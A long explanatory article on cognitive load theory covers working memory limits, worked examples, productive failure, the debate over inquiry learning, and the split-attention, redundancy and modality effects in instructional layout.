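# Cognitive load theory: how the presentation of information affects learning and decisions

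## Working memory, schemas and the kinds of cognitive load

Cognitive load theory is a theory of learning and instruction that John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, developed in the 1980s. It starts from the idea that a person can work on only a few pieces of new information at once. If a lesson or exercise takes up that small capacity with things that don't help, the person learns less, however good the content is. Sweller first described the theory in full in a 1988 article on problem solving, and it became one of the most popular theories in educational psychology. Designers of software and other interfaces have since borrowed its vocabulary.

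Cognitive load theory is about learning, meaning what people know or can do afterwards. Learning is different from how hard a task feels, since people can find a page easy and learn little from it. It is also different from the quality of a decision that someone makes with the information in front of them.

Cognitive load theory rests on a model of the mind with two main parts. Working memory holds and processes the information a person is using right now, and long-term memory stores what the person has learned. New information has to go through working memory to reach long-term memory, and old knowledge comes back into working memory when the person needs it. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin set out a model of this kind in 1968. In *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory*, Sweller (2023) traces his theory to when he applied that model to some odd results about problem solving.

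### How little working memory holds

New material disappears from working memory within seconds unless a person keeps going over it. In *Short-Term Retention of Individual Verbal Items*, Peterson and Peterson (1959) read 24 students three consonants, such as CHJ, and then a three-digit number. To prevent rehearsal, the student counted backward from the number by threes or fours, in time with a metronome, until a light came on, and then tried to recall the letters. Students recalled most of the items correctly after 3 to 6 seconds, but only about one in ten after 15 to 18 seconds.

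Three letters is below any ordinary estimate of working memory's capacity, so the students had not exceeded it. They lacked the chance to repeat the letters. In a second experiment, some students said the letters aloud for three seconds before they started counting. They recalled 34% of the items after 18 seconds, compared with 14% when they had no time to repeat them.

The other limit is on quantity, and it depends much more on the number of items than on the amount of information in them. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, measured information in bits (one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options). A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and people can repeat back about seven of them, or 23 bits in total. If the limit were on bits, people should recall about 23 binary digits but only two or three words, since a word drawn from a list of a thousand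 carries about 10 bits. When John Hayes read out lists at one item per second, people recalled about nine binary digits and about five words. Miller called these items chunks.

Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven in psychology was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and puts the real limit at three to five chunks. But Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list many studies with estimates nearer six or seven. Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Some researchers count only the things a person is remembering, while others also count the procedures the person is carrying out on them. When Morra and colleagues compared a task from each tradition, the estimates differed by one unit, which they attributed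 to a procedure taking up a unit of capacity.

It isn't clear that working memory is limited to a fixed number of items. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, a modelling paper, describes roughly two camps. On the "slots" view, a person can hold about four items precisely and loses the rest. On the "resource" view, there is no maximum number of items, but each extra item makes the person's memory of all the others less precise.

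For cognitive load theory, whether working memory holds four items or seven matters less than one might think, because the tasks Sweller is interested in contain dozens of pieces. A finding by Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, is probably more relevant. People memorised word lists and then had to say which word had been in a certain role. They made more mistakes as the lists got longer, but they mostly picked another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not been on it. They still knew the items but had lost track of which belonged where. If that holds generally, material in which everything depends on everything else should be particularly hard to think about, as Sweller supposes.

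### Long-term memory and schemas

Miller argued that people handle complicated things despite these limits by learning to make bigger chunks. Someone starting to learn telegraphic code hears each dot and dash separately. With practice, the operator hears letters, then words, then whole phrases, and can remember more of the message without holding more chunks.

His colleague Sidney Smith showed this with binary digits. Nobody in Smith's group could repeat the 18 digits 101000100111001110 after one hearing. But if the digits are split into threes and each triple is given a name from 0 to 7 (000 is 0, 001 is 1, up to 111), the string becomes 504716, and most people can remember six digits. Volunteers who studied such a scheme for five or ten minutes improved, though by less than the arithmetic implied, because they were still translating one group when the next one arrived. Smith then drilled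 himself until the translation was automatic and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

Cognitive load theorists call the organised knowledge that makes this possible a schema. A schema is held in long-term memory, and a person can bring it back into working memory as one element, however much it contains. Sweller's example is the phrase "the black cat". Someone who has never seen the Latin alphabet would see a long row of squiggles and have no hope of reproducing it from memory. A reader of English can easily write it down and can even reverse it mentally to get "tac kcalb eht". The phrase has eleven letters, more than either four or seven, but the reader has to hold only three words, whose spelling is already in long-term memory.

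Studies of chess players did the most to put long-term memory at the centre of the theory. In work published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move, and found that the best players did not look further ahead than good ones. But the best players did better when he showed them a position from a game for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. Most grandmasters rebuild quite complicated positions with virtually no errors, according to *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009), and weaker players do progressively worse.

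Chess masters remember real positions better than weaker players because they have seen a great many of them and recognise familiar groups of pieces in a new one. When Chase and Simon (1973) put the same number of pieces on the board at random, masters remembered them no better than weaker players did, which ruled out the explanation that masters simply have excellent memories. Later work qualified this slightly by finding that experts keep some advantage even with random material from their own field, as the title of the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* indicates.

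Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) write in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* that remembered positions, together with the best move for each, could "entirely" explain chess skill. The chess recall test alone doesn't establish that, since it shows only that stronger players remember positions better. They also hold that the limits on working memory effectively disappear when a person is dealing with knowledge from long-term memory, and Sweller says there are no known limits on how much of that knowledge a person can retrieve.

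Hayes's volunteers knew every word he read to them but still recalled only five, because familiar words in an unfamiliar order are still new material. There seems to be no known limit to how much knowledge an organised whole can contain, but a person can handle only a few unrelated wholes at once.

### Counting interacting elements

How complex something is therefore depends on what a person already knows. Sweller measures complexity by element interactivity, the number of pieces of information a person has to process together because each depends on the others. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, define an element as a concept or procedure a person needs to learn. The word "dog" is three elements for someone learning to read English but one for a fluent reader.

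A list of foreign vocabulary has many elements but almost no interactivity between them. Similarly, you can learn that Na is the symbol for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Learning all the chemical symbols is difficult because there are many of them, but it isn't complex in this sense, and it places little load on working memory at any one moment. The same distinction applies to software. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* gives the example of a beginner in Excel, who can learn the bold button without knowing about italics.

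Algebra is different. A change to one part of an equation affects all the rest. Chen and colleagues count what a novice has to take in to understand the solution of a/b = c for a:

| What the novice takes in | Running count |
| --- | --- |
| The equation a/b = c, symbol by symbol | 5 |
| The goal, to solve for a | 6 |
| Multiplying the left side by b will get rid of the denominator, and gives ab/b | 10 |
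| To keep the two sides equal, the right side needs the same treatment | 13 |
| The new equation ab/b = cb, symbol by symbol | 20 |
| On the left, the b on top cancels the b underneath and leaves a alone | 27 |
| a = cb is the solution | 28 |

An expert who has the whole procedure in long-term memory has a count of about 1. Sweller makes the same point with a slightly longer problem, solving (a + b)/c = d for a, which he estimates is a single element for most readers of his article. He gives no figure for students, but the procedure above takes their total past 50, since they have to clear c as shown and then subtract b from both sides.

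These numbers look more exact than they are. For 3x = 9, Chen and colleagues get 15 by counting only the symbols in the three lines of the solution (3x = 9, then 3x/3 = 9/3, then x = 3). Counting a/b = c the same way gives 16, but their figure is 28 because it includes the reasoning between the lines. Memorising the formula for the area of a parallelogram scores 4, while memorising a much longer trigonometric identity scores 1, on the grounds that a learner can remember or forget any part of the identity without affecting the rest. The same seems true of the parallelogram formula.

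Chen and colleagues accept that the counts are estimates, because researchers can't inspect exactly what a learner already knows and have to rely on a test or a teacher's judgement. They argue that the errors don't matter in most experiments, which compare materials with very different counts. This argument holds for counts of 28 and 1, but it would not hold for 8 and 12.

Working memory holds four elements, or seven on a higher estimate, yet people learn algebra that involves 28. According to Chen and colleagues, people learn very complex material in two stages. They first learn the pieces separately by rote, and only later combine them and understand the material. By then each piece is a small schema, so there are fewer things to hold together. The Petersons may have observed the start of this process in their experiment with consonants. When students had repeated the letters aloud for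 three seconds, getting one letter right made it much more likely that they got the next one right (85% against 64%, after nine seconds of counting), as if the three letters were starting to become a single unit.

Cognitive load theory does not cover some very complex learning. Children learn to understand and speak their first language without lessons, even though a spoken language has huge numbers of interacting elements. Sweller follows the psychologist David Geary in treating a first language as knowledge that humans have evolved to pick up. The theory covers knowledge that a culture finds useful and has to teach, such as reading, mathematics and technical subjects.

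### Intrinsic, extraneous and germane load

Cognitive load is the demand that all this makes on working memory. Sweller and colleagues divide it by where it comes from.

Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, given what the learner already knows. It is fixed for a given learner and a given piece of material. A teacher can lower it only by teaching something simpler or by teaching some of the parts first.

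Extraneous load comes from how material is presented or from the tasks the learner must do with it. A diagram with its labels listed on the next page creates extraneous load because the reader has to hold a label in mind while searching for the part it belongs to. The search adds interacting elements that are unrelated to the subject. An instructor can remove this load without changing what the student is supposed to learn.

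The meaning of germane load has been less settled. In 1998, Sweller and colleagues treated it as a third load that added to the total but helped learning. After experimental results failed to fit that version, they redefined it as the working-memory resources a person devotes to intrinsic load, so it no longer adds to the total. Recent papers such as *Rethinking pre-training* still list three loads, so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends.

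The central claim is that intrinsic load (I) and extraneous load (E) add up, and that learning suffers when I + E is greater than the person's working-memory capacity (C). Extraneous load then takes capacity that the person needed for the material, leaving only C − E for dealing with I.

Bad presentation does not always harm learning. Suppose working memory can hold four elements, a word and its translation take up two, and a clumsy page layout adds two more. The total is four, so the student will probably still learn the word. If the same layout is used for an algebra step that takes up four elements, the total is six, which exceeds capacity, and the layout interferes with learning.

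Sweller and Paul Chandler tested this pattern directly in 1994, in four experiments in which people learned to use computer programs. They estimated the interactivity of the material by counting the elements it would have for a novice. Better layouts produced large gains when interactivity was high, but Chen and colleagues report that the gains disappeared when it was low. Four experiments by the people who proposed the theory don't settle the question, but a general preference for tidy pages would not predict that the benefit disappears for easy material.

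The sharp threshold is more doubtful than the pattern. It fits the slots view of working memory, in which performance doesn't suffer until the slots are full. If the resource view is right, each extra element should make memory for the others slightly less precise even when there is capacity to spare. A clumsy layout would then impair learning on easy material too, though perhaps too little for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. On either view, the harm should grow with how complex the material is for the reader. So a layout or worked solution that helps a beginner may do nothing for someone who knows the subject, and can even hinder them, a finding known as expertise reversal.

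## How solving a problem can prevent learning from it

Cognitive load theory began with a number puzzle. In the early 1980s Sweller and two research students, Bob Mawer and Wally Howe, showed undergraduates a starting number and a goal number and asked them to turn the first into the second. They could only multiply by 3 or subtract 69, as often as they liked and in any order. A computer did the arithmetic, so they just had to choose each move.

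The researchers had picked the numbers so that one recipe solved every problem: multiply, subtract, and repeat until the goal number comes up. Turning 54 into 210 is the example in *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?*, an essay on the history of the theory. Someone who doesn't know the recipe will probably multiply when the number is too small and subtract when it is too large, which takes longer:

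| Move | Alternating | Multiply if too small, subtract if too large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 54 | 54 |
| 1 | × 3 = 162 | × 3 = 162 |
| 2 | − 69 = 93 | × 3 = 486 |
| 3 | × 3 = 279 | − 69 = 417 |
| 4 | − 69 = 210 | − 69 = 348 |
| 5 | | − 69 = 279 |
| 6 | | − 69 = 210 |

The right-hand route is a simple case of means-ends analysis, in which a person repeatedly chooses a step that seems to bring them closer to the goal. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described it in 1972 as the strategy people typically use when they don't already know how to solve a problem.

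Most of the undergraduates solved the puzzles without much trouble, including some that needed ten moves. But Sweller recalls that very few of them noticed the rule, which he could have told them in a few seconds.

He also recalls choosing numbers that made any other solution impossible, so that the students must have been using the rule without knowing it. But the table shows another solution for 54 and 210, and every puzzle with four or more alternating moves has a longer solution, because subtracting 69 before multiplying by 3 has the same effect as subtracting it three times afterwards. Some students may therefore never have used the rule.

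Others probably alternated the two operations without noticing the pattern. *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning* (Aditomo, 2009) gives the example of turning 31 into 3 by multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69, which goes 31, 93, 24, 72, 3. If you don't want to go below zero, you can't subtract 69 from 31 or 24, so you have to multiply. The result is too big, so you subtract. You can get to 3 by looking only at the current number.

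One group in the experiments did learn the rule. Christian Bokhove, who researches mathematics education, writes in Tes' *Why teachers should revisit old education research* that after each puzzle, the experimenters showed this group the solution, together with the solutions to earlier puzzles, and asked them to memorise the sequence of moves. The other group just solved the puzzles. The group that had seen past solutions did much better on a final ten-move puzzle. They did worse on an easy puzzle, such as turning 35 into 315 by multiplying twice, probably because they kept trying to alternate moves.

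Seeing past moves did not always help people solve new problems. After two further experiments, Sweller, Mawer and Howe concluded that people also had to recognize that the new problems were closely related to the old ones.

### Why the search gets in the way

Before moving from the puzzle to the classroom, Sweller spent several years trying to work out why people could solve a problem and learn so little from it. He argued in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) that solving a problem by means-ends analysis and learning how to solve it are different activities, and that the first uses up the working memory needed for the second.

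Someone using means-ends analysis has to keep in mind their current state, the goal, the difference between them, and the operations that might reduce it. In the puzzle, these are the current number, the goal number, whether the current number is too big or too small, and the two permitted operations. To notice that the moves alternate, they would also have to remember and compare their last few moves, which they don't need to do to choose the next one.

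School problems often add subgoals as well. Suppose a diagram shows a triangle with angles of 50 and 60 degrees. At the third corner, one side continues past the triangle, and the question asks for the angle x outside it. A beginner tends to work backwards. To find x they need the inside angle next to it, and to find that they need the two given angles. Before they calculate anything, they are holding about six things in mind: x, the angle next to it, the two given angles and two rules (angles on a straight line add up to 180 degrees, and so do the angles of a triangle).

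Now suppose the student has to find as many angles as possible. They see 50 and 60, work out that the third angle is 70, and write it down. They then use the 70 to work out that the angle beside it is 110. The student has to keep three things in mind for the first step and two for the second. They also work forwards from what they know, as someone who knew the subject would.

Sweller wrote a computer model of this difference during a stay in Pittsburgh in 1984. The program solved problems either by means-ends analysis towards a specific goal or by working forwards with an open-ended one. By its own count, it had to hold more statements in working memory when it used means-ends analysis. This supports the argument that a backward search takes more bookkeeping, but the result comes from a program, not people, and Sweller wrote the program to show that problem solving imposes a heavy load.

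The 1988 paper also reports experiments with people. Sweller treated solving the current problem as a student's main task and learning from it as a second task that could use only the capacity left over. To measure this capacity, he asked students to recall the information and the solution from the previous problem. They remembered more when they worked in a way meant to put less load on them.

The explanation may not need working memory. Sweller's earlier papers explained the same results by attention, arguing that people who are watching the goal aren't watching their own moves. According to the essay *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?*, he accepted that the two descriptions were often interchangeable in practice.

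The two accounts differ when a problem is easy. People with capacity to spare should notice the pattern if the trouble is a lack of capacity, but they can still miss it if the trouble is where they direct their attention. A puzzle that most people solve easily, with a computer doing the sums, seems a strange example of overload. But two numbers, two operations and a comparison come to about five items, which is roughly where Cowan puts the limit. The memory test doesn't settle which account is right, because a student who never attended to the last solution would also fail to recall it.

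### Taking away the goal, and then the problem

If working towards a specific goal stops people learning, removing the goal should help. Sweller tested this before he published the theory. *Story of a Research Program* (Sweller, 2016) describes the first experiments, which he ran on puzzles with the psychologist Marvin Levine, and later ones on geometry and physics, which he ran with three schoolteachers. People who worked without a specific goal did better on new problems afterwards. Cognitive load theorists call this the goal-free effect.

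Open-ended questions only work in some kinds of problem, I'd guess mainly those where there are few things to find.

A triangle diagram has only a few unknown angles, and a student can find them all in a minute. But a student who tries to transform an algebraic equation in every way they can could continue indefinitely without learning anything useful.

Worked examples go further and remove the search altogether. A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out step by step for the student to study. Unlike a bare answer, such as one copied from an AI system, it shows the steps the student is supposed to learn.

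Sweller and Cooper published the first evidence for worked examples in 1985, from five experiments on algebra. In four of them, ninth-graders learned to solve equations such as a = ag + b for a. Some students solved a series of problems in the usual way, while others alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem.

The students with examples finished the material much faster, and they later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. The fifth experiment held study time equal, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper. The students who studied examples still took about half as long on similar test problems and made about a fifth as many errors.

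These gains disappeared when the test problems had a different structure from the ones the students had studied. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners learn a few specific patterns, and learn general rules of algebra only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems. The 1985 result is therefore strong evidence that examples teach a procedure quickly, but not that they teach students to adapt it.

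Later studies had mixed results. Of the four studies in Aditomo's review that compared worked examples with ordinary problems, one, on calculating averages, found gains from the examples on modified problems as well as similar ones. Another, with eight- to ten-year-olds doing arithmetic word problems, found no advantage for examples. Most of the studies in the review took place in one short session with a test straight afterwards, so they provide little evidence of what students would remember a month later.

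For several years, Sweller's group found no benefit from worked examples in geometry and physics, until they changed the layout so that readers no longer had to split their attention between a diagram and the text. Examples also help only if students read them. Jeroen van Merriënboer, who taught beginners to program, found that his students often skipped the examples, so he gave them partly finished programs to complete or change, which they couldn't do without studying the code.

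### How much worked examples help

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 181 effect sizes from 55 studies. Students who studied worked examples scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on average than students in the comparison groups, who mostly did more usual work such as solving practice problems. The University of Delaware, where some of the researchers worked, estimates that this would move an average student up 18 percentile points, from the 50th to about the 68th.

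That is a large effect for something that requires so few resources. It also doesn't depend on Sweller's early experiments, since only four of the 43 articles came out before 2007. Most of the studies took place in classrooms, many of them with middle-school students learning algebra or geometry.

Barbieri and colleagues then looked at what made the effect larger or smaller:

- Correct examples worked better than incorrect ones, and better than a mixture of the two.
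- Examples that came with prompts to explain the steps to oneself worked less well than examples without them.
- Examples helped by a moderate amount both when students were learning something new and when they were practising something they had already learned.

The result on self-explanation is surprising if you expect students to learn more when they have to think harder. A load theorist could say that beginners need all their capacity to follow the solution and have none left for explaining it. The result comes from comparing different studies, though, and the studies that used prompts may have differed in other ways. But three experiments in Aditomo's review tested such prompts directly. Two found no benefit, and one found that the prompts made results worse.

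The result on practice does not fit the theory well. It implies that examples should lose their advantage once students know the procedure, because students no longer have to search for a solution. Perhaps many students who were "practising" had not yet learned the procedure very well.

None of this shows that examples work by reducing load, since you would expect better test scores under almost any explanation. To test whether they do, researchers have to measure load as well as learning. Fonseca, Tipoe and Ganotice (2026) did this in *Comparing the outcomes of the technology‐enhanced learning of sectional anatomy*, with medical students in Hong Kong who were learning to recognise structures in CT scans. Everyone had 35 minutes. The control group watched a video of about three minutes on how to read the scans, then spent the remaining time exploring them on a website. The other group watched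 a longer video (18 minutes for first-years, 23 for second-years) in which a teacher also pointed out the structures, then used the website for the remaining time.

| | First-years, control | First-years, demonstration | Second-years, control | Second-years, demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 54 | 56 | 28 | 31 |
| Test before (%) | 45.7 | 47.0 | 79.3 | 73.7 |
| Test after (%) | 74.4 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
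| Extraneous load (0 to 10) | 1.43 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.75 |
| Mental effort while learning (1 to 9) | 6.72 | 6.23 | 6.32 | 5.97 |

The first-years who saw the demonstration did clearly better on the test. Among the second-years, who already knew more, the difference in final scores was not statistically significant. The demonstration group reported less extraneous load in both years, as the theory predicts, but mental effort did not differ significantly in either year.

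I don't think the load ratings explain much of the gain here.

Both groups rated extraneous load near the bottom of the scale, and their ratings differed by only about half a point out of ten. A simpler explanation for the demonstration group's better results is that a teacher spent 15 minutes showing them where the structures were, which is what the test covered. The study is good evidence that students new to the material learn more from a demonstration than from exploring alone, but it is only weak evidence about the reason.

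### When trying first helps

The strongest challenge to Sweller's view comes from experiments in which students try a problem before being taught how to solve it. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, calls this productive failure. In one of his experiments, students looked at the number of goals three footballers had scored each year and had to invent a way to measure who was most consistent. As expected, they didn't come up with the standard deviation, which their teacher then explained. Afterwards, they understood the idea better than students who had the lesson before the problems, and were about as good at the calculation.

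In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur pooled 53 studies that compared students who tried a problem before instruction with students who were taught first. Those who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on average, and the advantage was as high as 0.58 in studies that followed Kapur's design closely.

This figure is compatible with the 0.48 for worked examples because the two come from different comparisons. In the worked-example studies, one group studies solutions while the other mostly solves problems. In the productive-failure studies, both groups get a full explanation, one before attempting the problem and the other after. Sweller's undergraduates never got an explanation, so the 1982 puzzle experiment can't show whether failing to see the rule would have helped them understand it faster once someone explained it.

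The finding that students can learn more when they attempt problems before the lesson is still a problem for cognitive load theory. If searching for a solution leaves no capacity for learning, the time students spend failing should be wasted, and those who have the lesson first should learn more. Sweller replies that many of these experiments change more than one thing at a time. After a failed attempt, for instance, the teacher may go through the students' own solutions and show what is wrong with them, so the lesson differs in content as well as timing. He and his colleagues also point to two experiments that he published with Greg Ashman and Slava Kalyuga in 2020, in which students learned complex material better when the explicit teaching came first. The pooled average of 53 studies favors attempting problems first, but these two experiments tested the kind of material on which the theory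 makes its clearest prediction.

### The dispute over explicit instruction

This matters for schools because many science curricula ask students to find things out by investigation, an approach known as inquiry learning. In 2006 Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark argued that teaching with minimal guidance doesn't work, and they counted discovery, problem-based and inquiry teaching as examples. Aditomo replied that the mathematics experiments gave little support for such a strong claim. Defenders of inquiry also objected that good inquiry lessons contain a lot of guidance. Students solving algebra problems alone, as in the 1985 experiments, are a poor model for a class investigating something with its teacher's help.

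The argument resumed in 2022, when Lin Zhang, Kirschner, William Cobern and Sweller wrote that science education policy relied on the wrong evidence. They said that official standards drew mostly on evaluations of whole teaching programmes and ignored both controlled experiments and surveys that relate teaching methods to test results. They said both of these favoured explicit instruction. Ton de Jong and colleagues replied in 2023, arguing for a combination of inquiry and direct instruction. Sweller, Zhang and colleagues answered them the same year in *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper "Let's talk evidence"*.

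Much of the exchange is about what counts as a fair test. Researchers usually compare an inquiry programme with whatever schools were already doing. By Sweller and colleagues' account, de Jong's group defended this comparison by arguing that teachers and students are used to the old methods, so a new programme that still does better must have some merit. Sweller and colleagues answer that a new programme also brings new technology, extra training for teachers, perhaps more content, and the excitement of being in a study, so if students learn more, nobody can tell whether inquiry was the reason.

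This seems right, but it doesn't show that inquiry is harmful. The programme might have worked because of the inquiry or in spite of it. Sweller and colleagues admit that controlled experiments tend to be short and are hard to run in ordinary classrooms. De Jong's group also accused them of picking experiments from a small circle of researchers, and cited meta-analyses that favour inquiry. Sweller and colleagues accept those findings but say the meta-analyses mix controlled experiments with programme evaluations, two kinds of study that produce different results.

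Sweller and colleagues also complain that de Jong's group has no theory of how inquiry produces learning. Their own theory of explicit instruction is that humans have evolved to learn from each other and can take in far more that way than they can work out for themselves. That explains why a student should be told most things. It is less clear why the lack of a theory should count against a measured effect, since Sweller and Cooper published their results on worked examples three years before Sweller set out the theory that explains them.

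The two sides agree more than the tone of their debate suggests. Sweller and colleagues define explicit instruction as explaining concepts and demonstrating procedures in full before novices have to apply them. This definition allows open-ended problems later, and they want students to do more independent problem solving as they learn more. De Jong's group accepts that students need some explicit teaching, especially when they know little. The two sides mostly disagree about whether novices should ever attempt problems before being taught, which the productive-failure experiments were designed to test.

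### A narrower theory

Kalyuga, who had worked with Sweller on many of the theory's main results, took the evidence for productive failure seriously. In 2015 he proposed narrowing the theory so that it no longer conflicted with that evidence. He argued that the theory is about committing a particular procedure to long-term memory, and that students also need to learn other things, such as what they are being asked in a problem and what they would need to know to solve it.

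His example is the equation 2x = 10. Someone who has never seen an equation will probably try different numbers for x. This is a poor way to learn the procedure of dividing both sides by 2, but each wrong guess shows how the left side depends on x and that the two sides have to match. A student who understands that is better prepared to learn the procedure afterwards.

The essay *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?* compares this with what happened to germane load. In the 2000s, researchers used that idea to explain why some methods that increased load also increased learning. In one of van Merriënboer's experiments, for example, students who studied a more varied set of worked examples took longer and reported more effort but did better on the test. Sweller dropped germane load as a separate kind of load because researchers could then explain any result with it. If a harder method worked,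 they could conclude that the extra load must have been germane.

Kalyuga's proposal avoids that problem by narrowing the theory's scope, but Sweller has not accepted it. The proposal could create a similar problem if researchers decide what a lesson was for after they have seen the results, because they could then count any success from trying a problem before being taught as a different sort of learning. The narrower theory makes a testable prediction only if researchers say beforehand whether students are supposed to learn a procedure or understand the problem, and then test for that.

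## How layout adds to load, and why it depends on prior knowledge

Worked examples in algebra helped students from the start, but those in geometry and physics helped only after Sweller's group changed the layout. Sweller explains that the usual algebra layout is already good. To see how a + b = c becomes a + b − b = c − b, you only need to look at two lines, one directly under the other. A geometry solution usually has a diagram with a list of statements underneath, such as "angle ABC = angle XYZ". The statements make no sense without the diagram, and a beginner can't work out the solution from the diagram alone. So the reader reads a statement, finds the angles in the diagram, and goes back to the list for the next one.

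People learn less when they have to combine separate sources of information in their heads, which cognitive load theorists call the split-attention effect. Searching back and forth between the sources is extraneous load, and a teacher can remove it by moving the text next to what it describes.

### One solution in three layouts

Take the triangle with angles of 50 and 60 degrees again. Call those corners A and B, and let the side from B to C run on past C to a point D. The solution for the angle outside the triangle has two lines:

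- Angle ACB = 180° − 50° − 60° = 70° (angles of a triangle)
- Angle ACD = 180° − 70° = 110° (angles on a straight line)

A teacher can put these lines under the diagram, write each one inside the angle it describes, or show the diagram without them and read them aloud. By a rough count, this is what a beginner has to hold in mind to follow the line about angle ACD:

| Layout | Items in mind | Total |
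| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines under the diagram | A, C and D (to find the angle), 70°, the straight-line rule, 110° | 6 |
| Each line inside its angle | 70°, the straight-line rule, 110° | 3 |
| Lines read aloud | A, C and D (to find the angle), 70° (from memory), the straight-line rule, 110° | 6, shared between eyes and ears |

The 70°, the rule and the answer are the lesson itself, and they are the same in every layout. The letters only identify an angle, and the reader doesn't need them after finding it. If working memory holds about four new items, the layout determines whether the line fits. The count also depends on the reader. Someone used to naming angles by their letters takes in ACD as one item, which reduces the total for text under the diagram to four.

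Sweller's remedy was to put each statement next to the thing it describes, or to draw an arrow from one to the other. He cites his papers with Tarmizi (1988) and Ward (1990). Cenkci and Schroeder (2018), in *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments*, pooled 58 comparisons of integrated and separated layouts, with 2,426 participants. The advantage of integrated layouts was 0.63 standard deviations, which is larger than the average gain from worked examples.

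The effect doesn't always appear. Pouw and colleagues (2019) and Cammeraat and colleagues (2020) reused materials from earlier studies, exactly or with small changes, and found no difference between the layouts in learning or load. Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues, who cite both sets of experiments in *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials* (2021), suggest that the participants may have known too much about the subject to need the help. Both sets of experiments came out after the 2018 meta-analysis, so its average doesn't include them.

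Readers can also integrate text and pictures themselves. In several experiments, learners moved pieces of text onto a picture, by hand or on a screen. In another, adults who used a finger to trace the links between a text and illustrations of the heart did better on tests than adults who didn't. De Koning and colleagues asked some learners only to imagine moving each piece of text to its place in the picture. These learners did better than both people who studied the split layout without instructions and people who physically moved the text. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of learners who got a ready-made integrated version.

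This is awkward for the theory, because if mentally combining text and picture overloads people, asking them to do it should help much less than doing it for them. Perhaps many readers of a split layout can make the connections but don't try until told to. Sweller's early explanation of the number puzzles, that people weren't attending to the right thing, would also fit.

A second person can also make up for a poor layout. In an experiment by Guzmán and Zambrano, described in *Cognitive Load Theory* (Ouwehand, Lespiau and colleagues, 2025), individuals did better than pairs with complex material in an integrated layout, but pairs did better when the information was spread out. Two people can divide the searching, but when there is nothing to search for, talking may distract them.

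### When one source is enough

Chandler and Sweller found in 1991 that text should not always be integrated with its diagram. One of their lessons used a diagram of blood flow through the heart, lungs and body, with arrows showing the direction. The text had sentences such as "Blood flows from the right ventricle to the pulmonary artery."

Students learned more when the researchers removed the sentences, whereas moving them into the diagram did not help. Castro-Alonso and colleagues add that students even did better with the text separate from the diagram than inside it. They suggest that readers can ignore separate text but can hardly avoid text inside the diagram.

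Sweller calls this the redundancy effect. To understand one arrow, a reader needs the ventricle, the artery and the direction. The sentence gives the same three items in words. Someone who takes in both has six items to process, and has to match them up to find that the sentence adds nothing new.

You couldn't predict these opposite results from how the pages look. Both lessons have a diagram with short statements underneath, and in both the statements are about parts of the diagram. But a geometry statement is unintelligible without its diagram, and the diagram doesn't give a beginner the solution without the statement. The blood-flow diagram needs no help. Sweller therefore bases the design rule on the logical relation between the two sources:

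- If readers can't understand either source without the other, put the two together.
- If readers can understand one source by itself and the other adds nothing, remove the other one. Moving it will not help.

A designer can check which case applies by giving some readers the diagram alone and asking them questions about it.

The rule is clear for geometry proofs and for captions that only repeat a picture, but most textbook captions repeat some of the picture and add something new. A sentence might repeat that blood flows to the lungs and add that it picks up oxygen there. It would make sense to keep the part about oxygen, which the arrows don't show, but neither of these experiments shows how much repetition a reader can tolerate to get the new information.

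Redundancy does not always do harm, either. Ouwehand and colleagues report an experiment by Trypke, Stebner and Wirth (2024) in which people learned more, with a lower load, when they got the same information in images and written text. Getting the same words in both speech and writing, however, made learning worse. The image result is the opposite of the blood-flow result. The theory could explain it if the images were hard to understand without the words, but then it would be wrong to call them redundant.

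The effect of presenting the same words in speech and writing matters a lot in practice, because lecturers often read out their slides. Castro-Alonso and colleagues describe an experiment by Mayer and colleagues in which college students watched a narrated animation about lightning and did worse on later tests if the words also appeared on the screen. But in 57 results pooled in an earlier review, people who got the words in both forms learned slightly more, by 0.15 standard deviations.

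In *Multimedia Design for Learning* (2022), an overview of such reviews, Noetel, Griffith and colleagues report that the gain came entirely from adding text to speech (0.29), while adding speech to text had almost no effect (−0.04). Listeners who miss a word can find it on the screen, whereas readers can already go back a line. But if there is also a picture, the text competes with it for the viewer's visual attention. Lecturers should probably leave their script off a slide that shows a diagram, but may do well to put key words on a slide without pictures.

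### Reading the text aloud

Speech can also replace written text. In the triangle example, a beginner who hears the solution has as many items to deal with as one who reads it under the diagram. But cognitive load theorists assume that working memory processes what people see and what they hear partly separately, so spoken words take up less of the capacity needed for the diagram. They call the resulting gain the modality effect.

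The same assumption is central to psychologist Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning, which builds on cognitive load theory. Speech also helps more simply, by letting learners keep looking at the diagram. In eye-tracking studies that Noetel and colleagues cite, learners given both written text and pictures focused on the text at the expense of the pictures, and learned less as a result. When speech replaced the text, they looked at the pictures more and learned more.

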